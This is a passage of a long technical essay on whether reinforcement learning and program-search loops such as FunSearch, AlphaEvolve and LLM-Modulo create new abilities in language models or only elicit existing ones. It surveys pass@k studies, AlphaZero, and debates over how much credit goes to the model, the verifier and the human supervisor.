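where β sets the strength of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/p0(y)) over the trained model's outputs. At the best possible p, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so r(y) − β log(p(y)/p0(y)) must be the same for every output. Rearranging this gives

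p(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses this formula to analyse what training can add. The formula multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Right answers with a total probability of 0.1% before training would rise to 96%, but if they started at one in a trillion, they would reach only about one in 45 million. An output with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

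The formula also leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged, because they all get the same reward. If an elegant proof was a hundred times less likely than a clumsy one before training, it is still a hundred times less likely afterward.

According to the formula, training only shifts probability among outputs that the model could already produce. Taken literally, this rules out no outputs, because a language model gives every token, and therefore every output, some probability. Even a network with random weights gives some probability to every proof anyone has written. The useful question is what a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts.

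### Eliciting and creating

Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour already in this set more reliable, and creates one if it adds new behaviour to the set.

Li and Liu picture a landscape in which common behaviours lie in basins and rare ones in tails, where repeated sampling can still find them. Other behaviours lie behind barriers, because reaching them takes a long series of unlikely steps. Reward alone can make a behaviour in a tail more common. They think training usually can't cross a barrier without something that changes how the model generates its attempts, such as search, tools or rewards for partial progress.

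Whether a solution counts as accessible depends on how many attempts someone can make. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is accessible to a company that can check a million, but not to someone who asks a chatbot once. Li and Liu accept this and offer no single way to measure accessible support. They also reject the common assumption that imitation elicits existing abilities while reinforcement learning creates new ones. A model may gain abilities it could not otherwise have reached by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities reliable.

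The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Researchers average pass@k over many problems. A high pass@1 means the model is reliable, while a high pass@1000 means it can solve a wide range of problems at least occasionally.

### More reliable, but on fewer problems

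The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning does not create new abilities comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The paper compares how well models solve mathematics, programming and image-based problems before and after reinforcement learning. Most of the models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

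The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one of the group's own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

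An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The trained model has the higher average pass@1, 45% against 10.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, since a mathematics verifier usually checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems from one school-level set. Programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Their evidence that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model is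 weaker, because it comes from only two competition problems.

They found a different result for distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger model. A Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k they tested. So in their tests distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

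The losses are more surprising than the absence of gains, because the reweighting formula implies that the total probability of right answers to a problem should never fall. But the formula treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training that favours one method on some problems can therefore suppress a method that other problems need. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses mostly to problems that the base model rarely solves, because the small groups of attempts used for training seldom include a correct solution to them. In a study of 3,000 problems, keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the rarely solved ones preserved their solutions. The losses therefore seem to be a side effect of common training methods, and one that developers can reduce.

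### Training for longer

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time on varied tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved problems that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts.

Their method also changed what the penalty measured by periodically replacing the starting model p0 with the latest version of the trained model. In the ideal case, each replacement multiplies the probability of a right answer by exp(r/β) again, so a long enough run can make even very unlikely right answers likely.

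Steven Byrnes was not convinced that Liu's group had proved its claim. The group's graphs stopped at 256 attempts, so they don't show whether the starting model would have succeeded with more.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Liu co-wrote, tested the ProRL models with many more attempts per question, between 1,024 and 16,384. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Every other trained model in the paper's main comparison also lost more questions than it gained, although the net loss was tiny for some of the larger models.

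The 3.6-to-1 ratio of losses to gains exaggerates the difference because the starting model had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, which left far more to lose than to gain. The trained model failed on 7% of those and solved 6% of the remaining 841, even though these were the hardest. Some of the changes will also be due to luck, since a model that solves a question about once in a thousand attempts may or may not solve it during a given test. On a few puzzles, though, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested, so ProRL's claim appears true for some tasks but not for reinforcement learning in general.

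### Twenty steps in a row

Byrnes had another reason for doubt, which applies even if the starting model fails every attempt anyone could practically run. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 10^20 attempts on average. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time (0.95^20). Byrnes would not call this a new solution path, because the model could already take every step.

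By Li and Liu's definition it is clearly a new capability, since nobody can make 10^20 attempts. It is also accurate to say that the model already had the ideas. Which description matters depends on whether the question is where the ideas came from or what the system can now do. The claim that AI only interpolates is usually about what it can do, and this system can now solve a problem it previously could not.

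In this example, if training rewards only complete solutions, the model will almost never produce one to reward. Training could start with shorter problems, since even at 10% per step the model solves a two-step problem once in a hundred attempts. If practice on those raises the chance per step to 50%, the model will solve five-step problems 3% of the time, and training can move on to them. This requires problems of suitable difficulty and steps that carry over from one problem to the next.

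### Where the first success comes from

Controlled experiments support this account. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories that needed between 2 and 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range, which the models could already solve within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems just past that range, with 11 to 14 operations, improved pass@128 on harder problems by as much as 42 percentage points. A solution counted as correct only if both its intermediate steps and its answer were right, so lucky guesses do not explain the gain.

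Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the stories while keeping the arithmetic the same. Reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to the new setting when that setting made up none, or only 0.1%, of the training data from the imitative stage. Including 1% was enough for the skill to transfer, even on the longest problems.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) examined what happens when a model first has to combine two skills. The skills were moving the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, which turns 40718 into 07184, and adding three to the first digit, which turns 40718 into 70718. Three small language models learned to do each almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of 150 problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

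Reinforcement learning then had no effect on two of the models, but raised the score of the third, a version of Google's Gemma, to 48%. The difference arose because Gemma could already solve a few of the problems. Training logs show that before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave the training some correct solutions to reward. When Qu first showed one of the other models 100 worked examples of mixed problems, that model solved 6% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 45% afterwards.

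Other findings differ on how much help a model needs. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they had learned only separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models trained on two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while models trained only on the separate skills did not improve. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed near zero on most mathematics problems that needed a new strategy. Based on Qu's results, these findings may differ because some models found complete solutions by chance more often than others.

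*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that a model gets no training signal from problems just beyond its ability, and that some outside structure must first make the reward informative. A good curriculum can do this without giving the model any solutions.

### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison on the more recent Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, which they trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was still a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes, the trained Qwen model did better on both measures. The table shows this result alongside two results for ProRL from Wu and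 colleagues.

| Task and trained model | One attempt, before and after training | Many attempts, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring, ProRL | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Counting legs, ProRL | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 attempts) |
| BoxNet, Qwen3-14B | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% (1,024 attempts) |

Cheng and colleagues tested whether training changed the model's methods by using a language model to sort the solutions by main idea. On 240 questions, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base attempts compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left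 to search.

Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could not use a method. A method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Binary search is also a textbook technique, so the model had learned when to use it rather than invented it. Cheng and colleagues themselves explain their results as a change in how often the model picks strategies it already has.

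Much larger models may behave differently. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. They describe an early "discovery" phase, when the model became able to solve a wider range of problems, and a longer "sharpening" phase, when it became more reliable within that range. This would explain why researchers who study different stages of training disagree. But they also describe the discovery phase as unlocking dormant pathways, which sounds more like Li and Liu's tails than like creating new abilities. In a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a strong reasoning model from 2025, however, Yue and colleagues found the same pattern as in their smaller models.

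Training with tools may extend a model's range further. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77, and the gap had widened with more attempts. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. Even if training had no effect, chance alone would split six changed questions at least this unevenly about 22% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement. The evidence that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation is stronger. A model trained on worked examples of the same training questions solved 73. It missed nine questions that the reinforcement-trained model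 solved, and solved one that the reinforcement-trained model missed.

Outsiders can't run these tests on the strongest commercial models because the companies do not release the base models. The commercial models have probably also had far more reinforcement learning than the models in the published studies, so the losses in those studies may be weak evidence about the commercial ones.

### How much still comes from imitation?

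Byrnes argued more broadly in 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitative learning. He does not deny that reinforcement learning matters a great deal in practice.

Byrnes starts by comparing how much information each kind of training provides. In text prediction, the model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of perhaps 10,000 tokens gets a single pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. Byrnes estimates that even if half of all training computation went to reinforcement learning, it might supply only about 0.01% of the information. He would expect the changes to the weights to be similarly small.

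Byrnes's other main evidence is the reasoning that models write out. A verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward readable reasoning. If reinforcement learning had rebuilt the model's thinking, he would expect the written reasoning to drift towards strings of unrelated tokens. It has become somewhat odd, but people can still mostly read it.

He also compares imitation and reinforcement learning by how much each raises the chance of success. In an example with invented numbers, a random network completes a task with probability 10^−100, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation doubled the probability about 322 times, and reinforcement learning doubled it about 10 times.

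Critics reply that these are poor measures of importance. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time is useless for most purposes, so the last ten doublings of its success rate may be what make it useful. Most of the information a model learns from text is facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. A general method for solving problems may take up very little space by comparison, just as a programmer can write a powerful learning algorithm in a few hundred lines. Companies also use a substantial share of their computation for reinforcement learning, which they presumably would not do if more text prediction worked as well.

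A model's written reasoning could also stay readable even if the model had new ideas. Mathematicians usually explain a new proof in familiar words, and a model's readable notes can leave out much of the computation that produced them. Byrnes replies that a person who went from school mathematics to the research frontier would end up with notes that their younger self could not follow, and that reinforcement learning has not changed language models that much.

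Byrnes is probably right about where most of a model's knowledge came from. But his argument doesn't set a limit on what reinforcement learning can add. He acknowledges this by pointing to Go, where reinforcement learning supplied nearly everything.

### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo learned first from human games. In March 2016 it played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, and the network that had learned to predict human moves gave it a probability of about one in 10,000. Imitation alone would almost never have produced the move, but AlphaGo played it because its search through possible continuations rated it highly. AlphaGo went on to win the game and the match.

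AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, both from 2017, used no human games. They started from random weights and the rules. After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

The network in these systems takes a board position and produces two things, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a program uses the network to search a tree of possible continuations. It runs hundreds of simulations from the current position, and at each point it follows the move with the highest value of

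average result so far + c × network's probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well, and the second is larger for moves that the network rates as probable but the search has seldom tried. The constant c sets the balance between them. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates which player will win, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there.

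The search usually evaluates moves better than the network alone, because it also examines the positions that could follow. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 1%, but the positions after that move look so good that the search spends 300 of its 800 simulations on it. The program then trains the network to give the move a probability of 300/800, or 37.5%. It also trains the network's estimate of the winner on the actual result of the game. The next search starts from better estimates, so it can find still better moves for the network to learn.

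In a sense, the network still learns by imitation, but the player it imitates is slightly better than itself and keeps improving. Each position also provides detailed feedback on every move, whereas RLVR usually gives a single reward for a whole attempt. And because the system plays against itself, every game has a winner, so it never faces a task too hard to produce any success.

Language models lack several of these advantages. In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues put the number of possibilities at about 10^768 for Go and 10^10,000 for a language model's answers, which makes random exploration hopeless. Pretraining on text directs a language model towards sensible attempts, which makes rewards possible, but it also makes unusual attempts rare.

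AlphaZero is still a counterexample to the general argument that reinforcement learning creates no new abilities because it only reweights outputs a model could already produce. Its random starting network gave every legal move some probability, so training only shifted probability among moves it could already play, but the untrained network could not beat a champion.

But these abilities were narrow. AlphaZero's developers used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but they trained a separate network from random weights for each game, and none could play the other two games. Reinforcement learning transfers unevenly in language models. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved some other skills and damaged others, and that the same skill often improved in one model, Qwen or Gemma, and got worse in the other.

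Systems that generate their own training data can also fail outside it. KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, plays far better than any human. In work first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, and the opponent won up to 97% of games, even though it lost to amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect until too late. Such rings are rare in normal play, so few had probably appeared in KataGo's games against itself. A strong amateur learned the method and beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games.

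KataGo's developers later added positions of this kind to its training. A 2024 follow-up study tested that defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on it.

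## What changes when a model can search, write code and test the result?

AlphaGo found its 37th move against Lee Sedol by search rather than imitation, and researchers now use language models in a similar way. The model proposes a solution, usually as a computer program. Another program tests it, and the result goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The main argument against the claim that AI can only interpolate is based on this process. The system keeps the proposals that work and builds on them, so after thousands of proposals it may end up far from the training data, even if each proposal stays close to it.

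### One turn of the loop

Most of these systems keep a database of programs that all attempt the same problem, each with a score. One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. A controller, which is an ordinary program, picks a few high-scoring programs from the database and puts them in a prompt with a request for something better.
2. The language model writes a new program or edits one of the old ones.
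3. A computer runs the new program.
4. The verifier scores the output. The controller discards programs that crash or break the rules and stores the others, so that the best can appear in later prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares this to natural selection, where the model supplies the variation and the verifier does the selecting. The user normally writes the verifier and a first program, which can be very crude.

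Running a program provides information that was not in the training data. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a prompt containing two programs that train an image classifier, one to an accuracy of 79.6% and the other to 86.2%. Both use common techniques that a model could have learned from text, but the accuracy figures come from running the programs. In mathematics, a program's score follows from the definitions, so a perfect reasoner wouldn't need to run it. A language model is not a perfect reasoner, so it still benefits from the result. If one program in a thousand passes a test, identifying it provides about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000).

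The model's weights and training distribution usually stay the same throughout, but its starting point changes. After enough turns, the prompt may contain a program better than any in the training data, and the model only has to improve it a little.

### How checking changes the odds

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, the pass@k formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts and a 99% chance in five thousand. But a correct answer among a thousand is useful only if a verifier can identify it.

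Checking helps far more when a problem has parts that can be checked separately. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right 1% of the time needs 10^20 attempts on average if the verifier can only check the finished solution. If the verifier can check each step separately, the model needs about 100 attempts per step, or 1,000 in total. Even checking the steps two at a time reduces the total to about 50,000, since each of the five pairs takes about 10,000 attempts.

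The calculation assumes that each correct step raises the score, which isn't always true. Stanley calls a task deceptive if some steps towards a solution look unrelated to it or even like steps backwards. Budd and Scarfe give the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site. A system that kept only its best program would often get stuck on such tasks. Many systems therefore divide their database into "islands" that evolve independently, so an approach with a mediocre score has time to improve.

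### Eight thousand attempts at a puzzle

The simplest of these systems makes very little use of evolution. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (June 2024), Ryan Greenblatt described spending about six days getting GPT-4o to solve Chollet's ARC puzzles by writing programs. The model saw each puzzle as an image and as text, reasoned about the rule, and wrote a Python program to apply it. It did this about 5,000 times per puzzle. The verifier ran every program on the puzzle's worked examples, usually three. Greenblatt then showed GPT-4o the outputs of the 12 most promising programs and asked for corrections, which produced about 3,000 more programs. He chose the final answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced all the examples, with three guesses allowed.

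| Method | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| All prompts, plus corrections | about 8,160 | 50% |

These figures come from 100 of the public test puzzles, so they have a standard error of about five percentage points. ARC Prize reports that a version of the method scored 43% on a hidden set. That is far above the roughly 10% that GPT-4.5 later scored by answering directly.

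Each doubling of the number of programs solved about 3% more of the puzzles. This makes sense if the puzzles vary enormously in difficulty for the model. A thousand attempts are enough for a puzzle that the model solves once in a few hundred attempts, and two thousand are enough for puzzles it solves half as often. The method therefore keeps improving with more programs, but the number needed grows quickly. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million programs per puzzle.

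### A larger cap set

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, was the first of these systems to become well known for a new mathematical result. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Each point in this problem is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three add up to zero in every position, where totals wrap around at 3. For example, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set in two dimensions. With (2,2) included, they would no longer form one, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which counts as zero.

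Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions. The eight-dimensional problem has 6,561 points and about 3^1,600 possibilities, too many for any computer to try them all.

In FunSearch, the model wrote only a function that assigns each point a priority, not the cap set itself. The researchers wrote a short program, which they call a skeleton, that builds the cap set by adding points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that doesn't break the rule. At first the function gave every point the same priority. Each later prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, labelled in order of their scores, and the model wrote the next version in the series.

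After about a million samples, FunSearch found a priority function that produces a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. The largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly C^n points, and a related search raised the proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. FunSearch used Codey, a language model that Google had trained on a large collection of code, and the researchers did not train it further for these problems. They point out that a record can't have been retrieved from the training data, because nobody had found it before.

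### Forty-eight multiplications

FunSearch changed 10 to 20 lines of a single function. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples rather than millions. It used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems where the goal is to find the best possible construction of some kind. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements are tiny, such as the change in the bound for Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

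AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers with four rows and four columns) that takes 48 multiplications of one number by another. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of smaller blocks, and using his method both on the blocks and within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49.

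The exact scope of this record is narrower than many reports suggested:

- The method uses complex numbers, although it also works for matrices of ordinary real numbers. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had already reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0.
- Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but people could not use them recursively, which means applying them to blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method is recursive, so it multiplies 16×16 matrices with 48² = 2,304 multiplications, compared with 49² = 2,401 for Strassen's.
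- For very large n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows like n^2.79 with the new method and n^2.81 with Strassen's. Mathematicians had already reduced the exponent to about 2.37 with methods too unwieldy for practical use.

Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* reports that the best known method for multiplying 4×4 matrices still takes 48 multiplications, now also without using complex numbers, and lists doing it in 47 as an unsolved problem. An OpenAI algorithm has since lowered the exponent for large matrices to 2.25. Shpilka (2026) explains the algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

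How AlphaEvolve reached 48 multiplications matters more for the interpolation claim than the record itself. The language models improved a standard program that searches for such methods numerically, rather than writing out the multiplications themselves. They added random noise to make the search explore more, a penalty for numbers that were not close to whole or half numbers, and a schedule that varied these settings over time. A machine learning textbook might describe any one of these techniques. The program found the method after 15 successive changes.

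If one proposal in a hundred had been useful at each stage, making all 15 changes in a single guess would have taken 10^30 attempts, while making them one at a time would have taken about 1,500. So the proposals may well have been recombinations of familiar techniques, or interpolation in the loose sense, even though they led to a method that nobody had found in 56 years of trying.

### Open successors and a different approach

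AlphaEvolve is not public, but several groups have built open versions. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) report in *CodeEvolve* that their system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. It can run on models with freely available weights, so the method doesn't depend on Google's models or computing budget.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines four other open systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. Its data come from 121 runs of 100 turns each, with five language models and 16 tasks. The most common type of edit changed a number in an existing program. Edits that added an outside software library or changed the program's basic design were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

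For some mathematical problems, Pelleriti and colleagues also took a program from the middle of a run and let a standard optimiser adjust only its numerical settings, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the best program of the whole run. In one geometry problem, the full run scored 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program scored 0.886. Much of the later "evolution" in these runs was therefore an inefficient way of tuning numbers, although the language model had produced the designs that the optimiser tuned.

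By late 2026, the strongest results no longer required an evolutionary search of this kind. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open research problems and published 730 manuscripts, most of them written by the model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), reports that the selected results took an average of about three hours of computation each, and that about 42% of the main results have been translated into a form that a computer can check. A reasoning model can try an approach, notice that it fails and try another within a single long answer, so the model itself probably now does some of the work of the outer loop.

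### Kambhampati's division of labour

Subbarao Kambhampati, who called language models "N-gram models on steroids", is also one of the main advocates of putting them in such loops. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model cannot plan or check plans by itself, but is a very good source of ideas. In the LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether a robot hand is empty before it picks up a block. Soft critics judge qualities such as style, and can themselves be language models. The critics may reject the plan without comment, list everything wrong with it, or suggest a repair. A controller combines their comments into the next prompt.

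The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it, so any plan it returns is correct as long as the critics are. But the critics can't guarantee that the system will find a plan. That depends on whether the model ever proposes a good one.

On the ordinary Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 alone solved about a third, and the framework raised its success rate to 82% with up to 15 rounds of criticism. On a travel-planning test, the best earlier methods got GPT-3.5 to a valid plan only 0.7% of the time. A loop with automatic critics did about six times better.

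Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a test in which GPT-4 criticised its own attempts to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It did worse with its own criticism than with none, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. It did better when a reliable external check replaced its own criticism.

### What does the model contribute?

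The evidence shows that the choice of model matters a great deal, though more in some systems than in others. If the verifier alone were responsible for the results, almost any source of variation should be good enough, as random mutation is in evolution.

Generating programs purely at random would almost never solve a puzzle. Typical models choose each token from a vocabulary of around 50,000, so there are about 10^470 possible programs of 100 tokens. Even if a billion billion of them solved a given puzzle, a random search would take around 10^452 attempts. Greenblatt's search succeeded with thousands, so GPT-4o must have put a huge share of its probability on programs that were nearly right. He makes the same point about his results and concludes that the model learns something about each puzzle from the examples in its prompt.

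A fairer test keeps the verifier and changes the quality of the proposals. The disguised version of Blocksworld does this, because changing the words doesn't affect the plan checker. With the same checker and the same number of rounds, success fell from 82% on the ordinary problems to about 10% on the disguised ones. The model could hardly produce a plausible plan in the strange vocabulary, so the checker had almost nothing to accept. This result supports critics of AI in one respect, because it shows that the model's weakness on unfamiliar problems can also limit a search. But it also means that the verifier alone can't explain the 82%.

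DeepMind's own comparisons are less consistent. FunSearch got no benefit from larger models, and its results were not very sensitive to which model it used, as long as the model had trained on enough code. AlphaEvolve's results improved as the models improved. The size of the task probably explains the difference. In FunSearch, the model only had to write a few lines and could make a million attempts, so even a weak model would eventually produce something good. AlphaEvolve required coordinated changes to a long program and made far fewer attempts.

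Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of a breakthrough was luck. They took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and ran each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored 76% as well as the original. This suggests that the prompt and model made a fairly good result likely, and that the rest of the original's score was due to luck. None of these comparisons replaces the model with random edits while keeping the starting program and budget the same, which would be the most direct test of what the model adds.

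### Who deserves the credit?

Critics of the interpolation claim often cite these systems as counterexamples. Some of the defenders' replies concern what the systems can do, and others concern whether the model, the verifier or the engineer should get the credit. The two kinds of reply are easy to confuse, but the question of credit matters to someone asking whether the model is creative and not to a company that just wants a better algorithm.

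Budd and Scarfe call AlphaEvolve's results more creative than those of language models alone, but they credit the understanding to the verifier and so say it "comes from outside the system". This objection is mainly about credit and is not very convincing for cap sets. The cap set verifier checks whether any three points add up to zero, which defines the problem but gives no information about how to solve it. Mathematicians had the same definition for decades without finding a cap set of 512 points.

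People also depend on outside checks. A chemist with a theory about a reaction has to run the reaction to test it, and still gets the credit for the discovery. Budd and Scarfe themselves cite Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that all real gains in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention". If he was right, relying on an outside test doesn't distinguish machines from people.

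Another claim is that models lack the ability to judge their own work, and the evidence for it comes mostly from GPT-4 and other models of that period. Jeremy Berman's later ARC system, which briefly held the record on ARC-AGI-2, had Grok-4 write rules in English and used other language models to apply them to the examples. Language models therefore did most of the checking, although an ordinary program still compared the final grids with the correct ones.

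### The supervisor illusion

Budd and Scarfe also describe a "supervisor illusion", in which an expert gets impressive work out of a model by writing precise prompts, rejecting bad answers and steering it towards good ones, and then credits the model with the expert's own judgement. They think this difference in judgement explains why top engineers can hand over most of their coding while beginners using the same tools get poor results. They write that AI raises the minimum standard of beginners' work, but that how good the work can get depends on the supervisor.

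This is a good description of many conversations with a chatbot. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly compare repeated human prompting to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious cues from the people who questioned him. Their framework therefore keeps people out of the inner loop. A person helps set up the critics once for each kind of problem and clarifies what is wanted once for each problem, but does not comment on individual plans.

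FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have the same structure, so the illusion can't arise in quite the same way. Nobody read a million priority functions and steered the model towards the good ones. People applied their judgement before and after the search, and the work beforehand can be extensive. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. They often found out what they had failed to specify only when they saw the first results. Published successes may therefore mislead readers about what the system would do for someone who simply typed in a problem.

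In the cap set work, FunSearch and the researchers share the credit. FunSearch raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184 on its own. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated the coordinates in a highly symmetric way. They restricted later searches to solutions with that symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total improvement came after people had understood the first result. But the first result was already a record, and people had not noticed the symmetry until the search produced a program that used it.

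Researchers could test how much a model's ability depends on its supervisor by varying the supervisor and keeping the model fixed. OpenAI's evaluation on 4,000 problems comes closest to having no supervisor, because no expert could have guided each attempt closely, though people still chose the problems and selected which results to publish. If Budd and Scarfe are right about the ceiling, results obtained without close expert guidance should be clearly worse than those experts get by working with the model.

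### A search space that somebody else chose

Another objection is that the system can only find what its search space already contains, because its designers defined that space. Budd and Scarfe say that a critic makes a model more creative within the critic's domain but also confines it there. In Boden's terms, such a system could explore the space but not transform it.

These systems searched within limits that people had set. FunSearch's skeleton always added points one by one in order of priority, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed skeleton may rule out some programs. They used one because it confined the model's work to the difficult part. AlphaEvolve looked for matrix methods of the type Strassen introduced, and its verifier rounded every number to a whole or half number. The system could not have switched to a more interesting question about matrices.

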